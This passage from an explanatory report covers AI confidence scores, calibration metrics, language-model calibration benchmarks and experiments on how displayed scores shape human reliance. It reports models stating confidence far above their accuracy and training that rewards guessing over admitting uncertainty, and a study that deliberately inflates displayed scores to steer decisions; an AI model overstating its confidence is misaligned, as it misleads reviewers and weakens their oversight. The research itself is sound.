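Some confidence scores come directly from the calculation that produced the output. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, usually calculates a probability for each category and reports the most probable one. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on about ten years of Australian weather records to predict whether it would rain the next day. If such a classifier calculates an 80 percent chance of rain, it predicts rain with a confidence score of 80 percent.

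A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 95 percent each give 60 percent, and forty give 13 percent. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 95 percent for both answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that choices like this affect the measured confidence. The probability also applies to only one wording, so a model that could phrase a correct answer in many ways may give each version a low probability.

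Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62 percent of cases, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. Repeating a question exposes only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next.

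A separate program can also estimate how good an output is. In machine translation, quality estimation software predicts the quality of a translation without comparing it with a correct version. This software doesn't necessarily make the same errors as the translation system, but it does make errors of its own.

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it how sure it is. The reply is generated text, and it may not match the probabilities behind the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that either the stated confidence or the probabilities can be well calibrated when the other isn't. Scale, an AI company, found that changing the prompt changed how well OpenAI's o3 model was calibrated on one set of mathematics problems. Stated scores can also be coarse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language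 Models*, tested 11 models, and on one set of questions four of the six ordinary chat models gave only round numbers.

### Risk scores and similarity scores

A confidence score describes the system's output, whereas a risk score gives the chance of an event. The probability of haemorrhage in the opening radiology example is a risk score. If it is 15 percent, the software's yes-or-no answer would be that there is no bleed, with 85 percent confidence, not 15. The radiologist would still want to look closely, because a 15 percent chance of a bleed is alarming. Nizri and colleagues make the same point with a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who may well move it indoors if the chance of rain is 30 percent, even though a dry day is more likely. How high a risk should be before somebody acts depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which "Why a number makes a decision look objective"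 discusses.

A risk score can also fail to show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose a benefits office's software gives a claimant a 50 percent risk of missing an appointment. The software may have a long record showing that the claimant misses half of their appointments, or it may have almost no record at all. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, because it lies in the case itself, and the second epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. An official could reduce epistemic uncertainty by looking up more information, but the software displays 50 percent in both cases.

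A similarity score measures how alike two items are, such as two photographs of faces. People can easily mistake it for confidence because it often runs from 0 to 1 or appears as a percentage. A similarity of 0.92 does not mean a 92 percent chance that the photographs show the same person. One program might typically give 0.7 to two photographs of the same person, while another might give 0.95 to photographs of two cousins. To turn the score into a probability, somebody has to find out how often pairs with that score show the same person in similar searches.

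### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct at every confidence level, so that 90 percent of the outputs it gives 90 percent confidence are correct. If a weather model forecasts a 90 percent chance of rain on many days and it rains on only 70 percent of them, the model is overconfident. A single dry day after a 90 percent forecast doesn't show whether the model is calibrated, because calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

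*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes expected calibration error (ECE) as the most common summary of calibration in machine learning. To calculate it, researchers group outputs with similar confidence into bins. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of outputs that were correct. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

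Suppose a system states 90 percent confidence in 100 cases and gets 78 right, and states 60 percent in another 100 and gets 58 right. Its expected calibration error is

0.5 × |0.78 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.58 − 0.60| = 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.07

Nearly all of the 7-percentage-point error comes from the cases a reviewer is most likely to skip. A reviewer who trusted the 90 percent scores would expect to let 10 errors through in those 100 cases, but would let through 22. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a calibrated system would usually get between 84 and 96 of the 100 right.

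The result also depends on the bins. If 72 of the cases with 60 percent confidence had been right instead of 58, the system would be underconfident by 12 points in that bin and overconfident by 12 in the other, giving an error of 0.12. With all 200 cases in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75 percent, and the error would be zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

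In 2017, Guo and colleagues documented overconfidence in the neural networks of the time. Developers can often correct it by recalibration, which replaces each raw score with the share of past predictions with similar scores that turned out to be correct. Nizri and colleagues recalibrated their rain model and reduced its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy hardly changed (79.5 percent before and 79.7 percent after).

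### Discrimination

Recalibration corrects the scores but adds no information about which outputs are wrong. Identifying those depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones. A system that is right 80 percent of the time and always states 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, such a constant score has an expected calibration error of zero, even though it is the same for right and wrong answers. A reviewer who used it to choose which cases to check would do no better than choosing at random.

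Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence, written as a fraction, and the result, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better.

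The table compares three imaginary systems that each get 800 of 1,000 cases right. The questions have many possible answers, so a system's confidence in its top answer can be as low as 20 percent.

| | Constant score | Calibrated and informative | Informative but overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated confidence** | 80% in all cases | 95% in 800 cases, 20% in 200 | 99% in 800 cases, 70% in 200 |
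| **Share correct** | 80% | 95% and 20% | 95% and 20% |
| **Expected calibration error** | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| **AUROC** | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| **Brier score** | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| **Errors among the 200 lowest-scoring cases** | about 40 (chosen at random) | 160 | 160 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a system is in service. That is true for a hospital with a fixed rule, such as checking everything that scores below 60 percent. It would check none of the overconfident system's outputs and miss all 200 of its errors. But a hospital that always checks the 200 lowest-scoring cases needs only the ranking to be right, and would catch 160 errors with either of the informative systems.

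A good cutoff can also make up for scores that are consistently too high or too low. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), a simulated AI was right half the time, and an ideal observer could use its scores to sort 97 percent of its answers correctly into right and wrong. The best cutoff was 50 percent for one version of the AI, 75 percent for an overconfident version and 25 percent for an underconfident one. The next section covers whether people find such a cutoff.

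### How a sound-looking score misleads

Calibration holds only for the mix of cases it was measured on. Suppose software puts the label "haemorrhage, 90 percent" on 90 of every 100 scans with a bleed and 10 of every 100 without one. In a specialist unit where half the patients have a bleed, 90 percent of the labels are correct, so the score is accurate. The hospital then installs the same software in an emergency department where 1 patient in 10 has a bleed. Of 1,000 patients there, 90 with a bleed and 90 without one get the label, so only half the labels are correct, although each still shows 90 percent.

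Confidence scores can also become unreliable when cases get harder. Michael and colleagues isolated this effect by asking language models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the chance that each guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these stated chances with official life tables. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent, while the true chance was 9.6 percent. On the easiest questions, the models tended to be underconfident. Their confidence fell as the questions got harder, but by too little, so a model that is calibrated on a mixture of questions is likely to become overconfident if the questions get harder.

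Questions about real documents can get harder to answer without looking different to the person asking them. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis M. Sánchez (2026) gave AI agents 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 85.2 percent correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents and 67.5 percent when it held the whole collection. If a developer calibrated confidence scores on the smaller folders and the scores stayed the same on the whole collection, they would be about 18 points too high there.

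A confidence score that is calibrated on average can be too low for some people and too high for the rest. Suppose a system reports 90 percent confidence in every case, but is right 95 percent of the time for four fifths of the people it assesses and 70 percent of the time for the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. In 1,000 cases, the larger group of 800 has 40 errors and the smaller group of 200 has 60. The smaller group's error rate is six times as high, but a reviewer sees the same 90 percent score for both groups.

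Measuring calibration separately for each group would reveal the difference, but only if someone thought of the right groups. They might be defined by age or ethnicity, but also by an older scanner model or a handwritten form. In the life-expectancy questions, an average hides a similar difference between hard and easy questions, because overconfidence on the hard ones and underconfidence on the easy ones partly cancel out.

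The displayed figure may also measure something other than what the reviewer needs to know. Suppose police use face recognition to search a database of 100,000 people, and the program wrongly reports a match in 0.1 percent of comparisons between different people. The search will produce about 100 false matches. If the person they want is in the database and the program finds them, there is one true match among roughly 101. Unless something else distinguishes the matches, each has about a 1 percent chance of being right.

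A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 means that the program wrongly matches 0.1 percent of the pairs it compares in which the two people are different. An investigator who hears this figure may conclude that a match is 99.9 percent certain, but the chance that a match is wrong also depends on how many people the program searched. If other evidence had narrowed the search to 100 people including the right one, the program would produce an average of 0.1 false matches beside the true one, and about 91 percent of matches would be correct. At a passport gate, where the program compares each traveller with one photograph and nearly all travellers are genuine, almost every match would be correct at the same error rate.

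### How well calibrated current language models are

Michael and colleagues found that the 11 models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent across all question sets, while their answers were right 79 percent of the time. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones vary too much for a single figure to describe them.

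ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 percent. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, a middling value can come from a calibrated system that is often wrong. But a perfectly calibrated system can't score worse than 0.25, so 0.367 must reflect serious miscalibration. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

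Questions about the future are a harder test, because no model can have seen the answers in training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. All five were overconfident. The expected calibration error was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, and 0.395 for a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length. Only one model did better than simply predicting the rate at which such events usually happen.

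The evidence on whether longer reasoning improves calibration is mixed. It generally did for GPT-5 on ConfidenceBench, and reasoning models had much lower error than chat models on the life-expectancy questions (0.037 against 0.150). But Nel found the opposite with GPT-5.2. Reasoning may help more when a model can work out the answer or the odds than when it can mainly construct a plausible story about what will happen.

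Calibration errors are largest on very hard questions. Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, originally showed models with less than 10 percent accuracy and calibration errors above 80 percent. The most accurate model now listed gets 54.8 percent right with an error of 39, while the second gets 46.5 percent right with an error of 20, so the more accurate model is less well calibrated. The leaderboard uses root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than expected calibration error does. *Humanity's Last Exam* includes only questions that several leading models had got wrong. That selection favours questions on which models are confidently wrong, so the errors probably overstate what a user would meet in ordinary work.

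*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests models on naming the author of a text and compares each model's average stated confidence with how often it named the right person.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 22.3% | 14.8% |
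| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 43% | 5% |

Most of these models were usually wrong, but their scores could still be useful. According to *Frontier models need only one text*, Opus 5.5 gave a confidence of 25 percent or more for 18.1 percent of its answers, and 76.2 percent of those were correct. On the published figures, about 4 percent of the rest were correct. A user could therefore discard most of its wrong answers by ignoring those scored below 25 percent.

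The direction of the error can differ between models. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated how their own programs would score on tests they couldn't see. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for a program that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than 10 points. These are estimates of a test score rather than of the chance of being right, but a programmer who had learned to lower Opus 4.8's estimates would be wrong to lower Opus 5's.

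The same confidence score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different companies' models. In a chart-reading test, Sánchez found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98 percent confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3 percent of the time.

A confidence score may be least informative when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, which is when the reviewer most needs it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1. When players and an agent disagreed, using the agent's confidence to decide who was right worked little better than chance. In one example, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, and another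 correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. Scores can separate right answers from wrong ones well over a whole set of questions because easy questions get high scores, but the person and the agent usually agree on those questions.

Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how developers train and test models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training to follow instructions and give answers human raters prefer worsens calibration even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than admitting uncertainty.

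Developers seldom publish the calibration results that would help a buyer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. OpenAI had included some in its earlier report on GPT-4. A hospital that wants to know what a 90 percent confidence score means for its own patients will usually have to record the scores and find out which outputs were correct, including those its reviewers accepted without checking.

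## How confidence scores change what people decide

A hospital that knows what a 90 percent score means for its own patients still needs to know how its radiologists respond to one. People generally accept advice more readily when its confidence score is high and are warier when it is low, but their decisions improve only if the high scores go to cases the AI gets right and they can do something useful about a low score.

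### The case for showing a score

A pilot who knows only that an icing aid is usually right can't tell whether to follow it on a particular approach. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice in flight. They tested whether pilots would use it better if a display kept them updated on the system's confidence in its own performance. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan report in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) that pilots who saw the updates were less likely to follow the aid's recommendations blindly. This matters because Sarter and Schroeder had found that wrong advice about icing led to far more stalls than no advice.

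In a study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI model. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that they trusted the model more when its confidence was above 80 percent and were more sceptical when it was below 60. But Nizri and colleagues note that this was not enough to improve people's joint decisions with the model. Those decisions also depended on whether the person knew things that could make up for the model's errors.

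### Scores that point the wrong way

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles to see what happens when a system's confidence is misplaced. Each puzzle had five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system and could change their own. The researchers had scripted these answers so that 10 of the 20 were right, about twice as many as people got right alone in a pilot study. Each answer carried a label describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

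In 8 puzzles the system showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, so the label fitted the answer. In 7 it was the other way round, and in the remaining 5 the system was moderately confident. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label fitted and by 2 points where it didn't.

The researchers measured automation bias among people who had answered correctly before they saw wrong advice. They divided how often these people abandoned the right answer by how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence.

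Labels had an even larger effect when the advice was right. When people had been wrong and the system gave the right answer with high confidence, they corrected themselves more often than not. When it gave the right answer with low confidence, most kept their own wrong answer (the ratio of keeping to correcting was 6.29, compared with 0.54 for high confidence). Keeping their answer was usually a mistake even if they believed the label. Someone who gets 26 percent of such puzzles right, the average in the pilot study, should generally accept advice with a 40 percent chance of being right, unless they have a particular reason to trust their own answer. The label "slightly confident" doesn't give people enough information to make that comparison.

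Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but these labels were never wrong, which is closer to perfect discrimination. The 20-point gain therefore comes from labels that were always right, and the 2-point gain from labels that were always wrong. A real score would fall somewhere in between. The label fitted on only 8 of the 15 puzzles that had a high or low label, so it was almost worthless as a guide. Nobody told the participants this, and the labels continued to influence them.

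The size of the effect is uncertain because everyone saw the same label on each puzzle, and some of the wrong answers labelled high confidence may have been more tempting anyway. The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without labels, so it compares good labels with bad ones but can't show whether either is better than none.

Participants rated advice labelled high confidence as more useful than advice labelled low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label fitted the answer made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A hospital that chose software by asking its staff which product was most useful might therefore choose the one that showed the highest confidence.

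### Learning to discount a score

People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they find out often enough whether the system was right. Li and Steyvers showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgement. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Each person made 50 judgements about one of four versions of the AI.

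| Version of the AI | Accuracy in first 10 judgements | Accuracy in last 10 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 62% | 86% |
| **Overconfident** | 55% | 87% |
| **Underconfident** | 62% | 88% |
| **Reversed** | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident version of the AI accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first and 19 percent by the end. They still accepted 92 percent of its right answers by then, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious.

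The reversed version was more likely to be right when it stated low confidence. About this version, 44 percent of the people given it failed to learn this, meaning that they got no more than 60 percent of their last 20 judgements right. With each of the other versions, fewer than 15 percent failed by that standard. Developers are unlikely to release a system with a reversed score, but a reviewer has a similar problem if they mistake a low risk of a bleed for low confidence that there is no bleed.

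Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model that has two adjustable quantities. If *c* is the confidence the AI states and *v* is the chance that the participant gives it of being right, then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The fraction *c* / (1 − *c*) turns a probability into odds, so 80 percent becomes 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is 0 at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. Baseline trust, *b*, shifts every score up or down. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much difference the person sees between a high score and a low one. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* trusts a recommendation less as its score rises.

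At the start, participants had an average *b* of about 0.6 and *w* of about 0.7, so they took a stated 50 percent to mean about 65 percent and would accept any answer with a score above roughly 30 percent. By the end, those with the overconfident version had a *b* of −1.9 and a *w* of about 2.8. They now took a stated 50 percent to mean about 13 percent, and thought the AI more likely right than wrong only when its score was above about 66 percent. The ideal cutoff was 75 percent, so the average participant had made most of the correction needed. These estimates come from a model that predicted 75 percent of individual judgements, so they describe the group better than any one person.

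In the model, people adjust *b* and *w* after each outcome, by an amount that depends on how much it surprised them. Someone who doesn't learn the outcome makes no adjustment, which is a serious limit for many reviewers. Participants saw about 25 errors in a session that typically lasted nine minutes. If a hospital's software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a radiologist would need about 1,250 cases to encounter as many errors, even if every error were discovered.

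Many errors go undiscovered, which can make an overconfident score look accurate. Suppose a hospital's software assigns 90 percent confidence to each of 100 recommendations, but only 70 are correct, and the reviewer accepts them all. If the hospital later discovers 10 of the 30 errors, the reviewer will know of 10 errors in 100 cases, the number expected from a calibrated 90 percent score. This experience would strengthen the reviewer's trust in a score that is 20 points too high.

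The trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues offer some evidence of learning in a more natural setting, where players could also use their own knowledge. When a team's two AI agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27 percent of the time early on and 75 percent later. However, the question themes changed between rounds, and teams may have learned which agents to trust rather than how to read their scores.

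### Scores that make little difference

The same tournaments suggest that people make little use of a confidence score when they have other information. A researcher watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Teams cited the AI's confidence in only 2.2 percent of revisions, and those revisions were right 52.3 percent of the time. They cited agreement between the two agents in 54.8 percent of revisions and their own knowledge in 35 percent. The scores may still have influenced players who didn't mention them.

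Agreement can also mislead people. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams that had the right answer abandoned it more than 10 percent of the time. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other was right, teams kept their answer 64.5 percent of the time. Players seem to have treated the agreeing agent as independent confirmation, although it might have made the same error for the same reason.

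Making a score more accurate may not change decisions either. Nizri and colleagues tested their rain forecasts on 150 people and a similar model of loan repayments on 175. Each participant saw 20 forecasts. After each one, they said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan, then learned what had happened. Recalibration had removed most of the error in the scores, but people who saw the recalibrated scores reported no more trust in the system than people who saw the originals, and their decisions followed the forecasts no more closely. With only 30 to 35 people seeing each version, the experiments could have missed a small effect.

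Exaggerating the scores did change decisions. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. If 90 percent feels like 80, a designer who wants people to act on an 80 percent chance can display 90. Nizri and colleagues applied this adjustment to the calibrated scores. Participants' decisions then followed the forecasts more closely than with any other version of the scores in the rain experiment, and all but one in the loan experiment.

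Nizri and colleagues measured only how closely people followed a forecast, not how well they decided. The adjusted score is also deliberately miscalibrated, so a reviewer who took a displayed 90 percent at face value would let through about twice as many errors as expected. A reviewer who learned to discount the score, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, would undo the adjustment.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) also found that people can do better when an AI appears more confident than it should be, as both Nizri and Fregosi report. This makes sense if people were ignoring a lot of good advice. When an aid is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often tends to raise their average accuracy. But an exaggerated score also makes the aid's errors more persuasive, and the people harmed by those errors may not be the ones who benefit from the higher average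 accuracy.

A system's record may matter more to people than its stated confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that trust depended more on a model's accuracy, both the announced figure and what participants saw for themselves, than on its confidence. Nizri and colleagues describe the effect of confidence in that study as minimal, while Rezaeian and colleagues describe it as significant but weaker than the effect of accuracy.

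Rezaeian and colleagues studied 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Their AI system was 81 percent accurate overall. Clinicians trusted advice with a score below 90 percent slightly less than advice with no score (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), and agreed with it slightly less (by 0.19 points). A score of 90 percent or more made no clear difference to either. All the clinicians saw the advice without scores first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the change.

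According to the study's abstract, high scores substantially increased trust, and the resulting over-reliance made diagnoses less accurate. The detailed results do not show the rise in trust, and the evidence on accuracy looks like a misprint. In the published table, a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points with high scores is statistically significant (*p* = 0.020), but a fall of 8.7 points with low scores is not (*p* = 0.675). If both *p*-values were correct, the first estimate would be about 30 times as precise as the second, even though the same analysis produced them. If the *p*-values were swapped, the estimates would be about equally precise, and the significant result would be that clinicians did worse on images with low scores, perhaps because those images were harder.

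### Confidence in oneself

A reviewer who disagrees with an AI's recommendation has to weigh the AI's confidence against their own, so a displayed score could affect the decision by changing how sure reviewers are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as their age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 more alone. When working with the AI, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right in 80 percent of cases and stated an average confidence of about 80 percent.

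During the second round, participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards 80 percent, rising for some who had been less confident than the AI and falling for some who had been more confident. Their accuracy without help stayed at about 64 percent throughout. In that round, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so any further movement towards the AI's confidence increased their overconfidence. More confident participants had been slightly more accurate in the first round (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no clear relationship between confidence and accuracy in the second and third rounds.

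The change partly persisted in the third round, when participants no longer had the AI. It was weaker among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and the researchers found no clear lasting change among them. The most affected groups were those without this feedback, which most resemble reviewers who seldom learn the outcome.

However, no group made all 120 predictions without the AI, so some of the change in confidence might have happened anyway as people got used to the task. Everyone also saw an AI with the same average confidence. A stronger test would give some participants an AI that was 60 percent confident and measure whether their own confidence fell.

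When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with poorly calibrated self-confidence rejected its correct advice more often and followed its incorrect advice less often. Their final decisions were less accurate overall. Li and colleagues think inflated self-confidence made these participants rely more on their own answers. If so, displaying an AI's high confidence scores could make some people less willing to take its advice, although these correlations can't establish that the scores were the cause.

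Explanations can also make people more confident. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a paragraph written by a language model. They could revise their answer and their confidence at each stage.

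| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| **Confidence (1 to 5)** | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy, but only the explanation raised their confidence, and it did not make them any more accurate. The rise in confidence is small and may be partly due to seeing the puzzle a third time, because no group took a third look without an explanation.

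### Confidence conveyed by wording

A written explanation can make an answer seem certain even without a confidence score. A language model can write an orderly paragraph supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so a reader who takes fluency as a sign of accuracy will be too trusting.

In a second experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students among five groups, four of which saw answers from an AI that was right on 6 of 10 puzzles. Students who also saw a language model's explanation rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 16 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for students who instead saw the AI's probability for each option. This fits the worry about fluency, but with 20 students in each group, the differences between the kinds of support could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was also similar in all four groups with AI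 help.

A third experiment gave the opposite result. Eighty students answered verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers again chose questions so that the AI was right on 6 out of 10.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer only** | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| **Answer and probabilities** | 47.0% | 35.0% |
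| **Answer and an expert's explanation** | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| **Answer and the AI's explanation** | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Only the students with the AI's own explanation did better than the AI alone, which would have scored 60 percent. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanation didn't simply make them more trusting. A verbal argument about a verbal question is probably easier to check than a verbal description of a visual pattern, because the students could look for the step that failed.

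In this experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the numbers gave students little warning of its errors. The experiment therefore compares good explanations with bad scores, and it doesn't show that words are generally better than numbers.

People don't always check an AI's explanation for errors in reasoning. Gor and colleagues examined which features of an AI agent's explanation predicted that its answer was right, and which predicted that a team would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a right answer. Teams were more likely to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, which a language model can easily produce even when it is wrong. Answers whose explanations cited specific clues were more likely to be right and more likely to be chosen,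 perhaps because teams could check those clues against the question.

Replacing numbers with words such as "high confidence" creates a different problem, because the words have no agreed numerical meaning. Fregosi and colleagues chose such labels because they are easier to understand, but they note that some studies have treated 75 percent as high confidence and others as medium. Two reviewers might read the same label and assume quite different error rates without noticing that they disagree.

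### When a displayed score helps

The visual puzzles provide the best evidence that people waste useful information in a score. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of the students who had seen the AI's probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the AI's first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. They devised the rule afterwards and tested it on these same answers, so it might do less well with new ones.

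A confidence score can change both how many outputs reviewers check and which ones. Suppose an aid makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who checks a wrong output catches the error 80 percent of the time. The table shows how many errors the reviewer would catch under four arrangements.

| | Cases checked | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No score, random choice of cases** | 300 | 15 | 12 |
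| **Score is low for most errors** | 300 | 35 | 28 |
| **Same score, but reviewer checks less** | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| **Score is high for most errors** | 300 | 5 | 4 |

The score in the third row is as good as the one in the second, but the reviewer uses it as a reason to stop after the 50 lowest-scoring cases and catches fewer errors than with no score. An employer that introduces a score would need to maintain the amount of checking, unless checks are expensive and errors harmless. In the last row, the reviewer works as hard as before, but the score leads them to check the wrong cases.

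Most of these experiments asked people to consider every case, so they can't show whether scores lead reviewers to skip more cases. But Rezaeian and colleagues measured how long their clinicians spent on each image. Compared with having no score, clinicians spent about 50% longer when the score was low and about the same time when it was high. The scores therefore seem to have added work without saving any. However, images with low scores may have taken longer anyway, and clinicians with a queue of patients might save time even though these volunteers did not.

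More time on a low-scoring case helps only if the reviewer can use that time to reach a better answer. A radiologist can study the images again or ask a colleague, but an official who has only a score and a name has nothing more to study.

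## Why a number makes a decision look objective

An official who can't check a risk score can still point to it when a claimant complains. "The software put your risk at 73.2 percent" sounds more objective than "your claim looked odd to me", even if the official had good grounds for suspicion and the score had no sound basis.

"Objective" can mean at least four things. Suppose a benefits office uses software to estimate the chance that it has overpaid each claimant. The table shows what each meaning would require.

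| Meaning of "objective" | What it would require of the office |
|---|---|
| **Correct** | Of the claimants with a score of 30 percent, about 30 percent really were overpaid |
| **Reproducible** | Two officials who enter the same claim get the same score |
| **Free of personal discretion** | No official can change a score to suit a particular claimant |
| **Neutral between values** | The decision doesn't depend on anyone's view of which mistakes matter most |

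A process can be objective in some of these ways and not in others. Bathroom scales that always read 3 kilograms too heavy give reproducible readings and leave nothing to discretion, but the readings are wrong. A good doctor may make a correct diagnosis using judgement that a colleague couldn't reproduce. A speed camera can measure a car's speed correctly without involving a police officer, but the speed limit reflects somebody's choice between quicker journeys and fewer deaths.

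People seldom say which meaning of "objective" they have in mind. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) argues that the modern idea of objectivity mixes components that arose separately, so people now use the word for anything from empirical reliability to correct procedure to emotional detachment. An office can therefore show that its process is objective in one sense and get credit for being objective in another.

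### Why officials under suspicion turn to numbers

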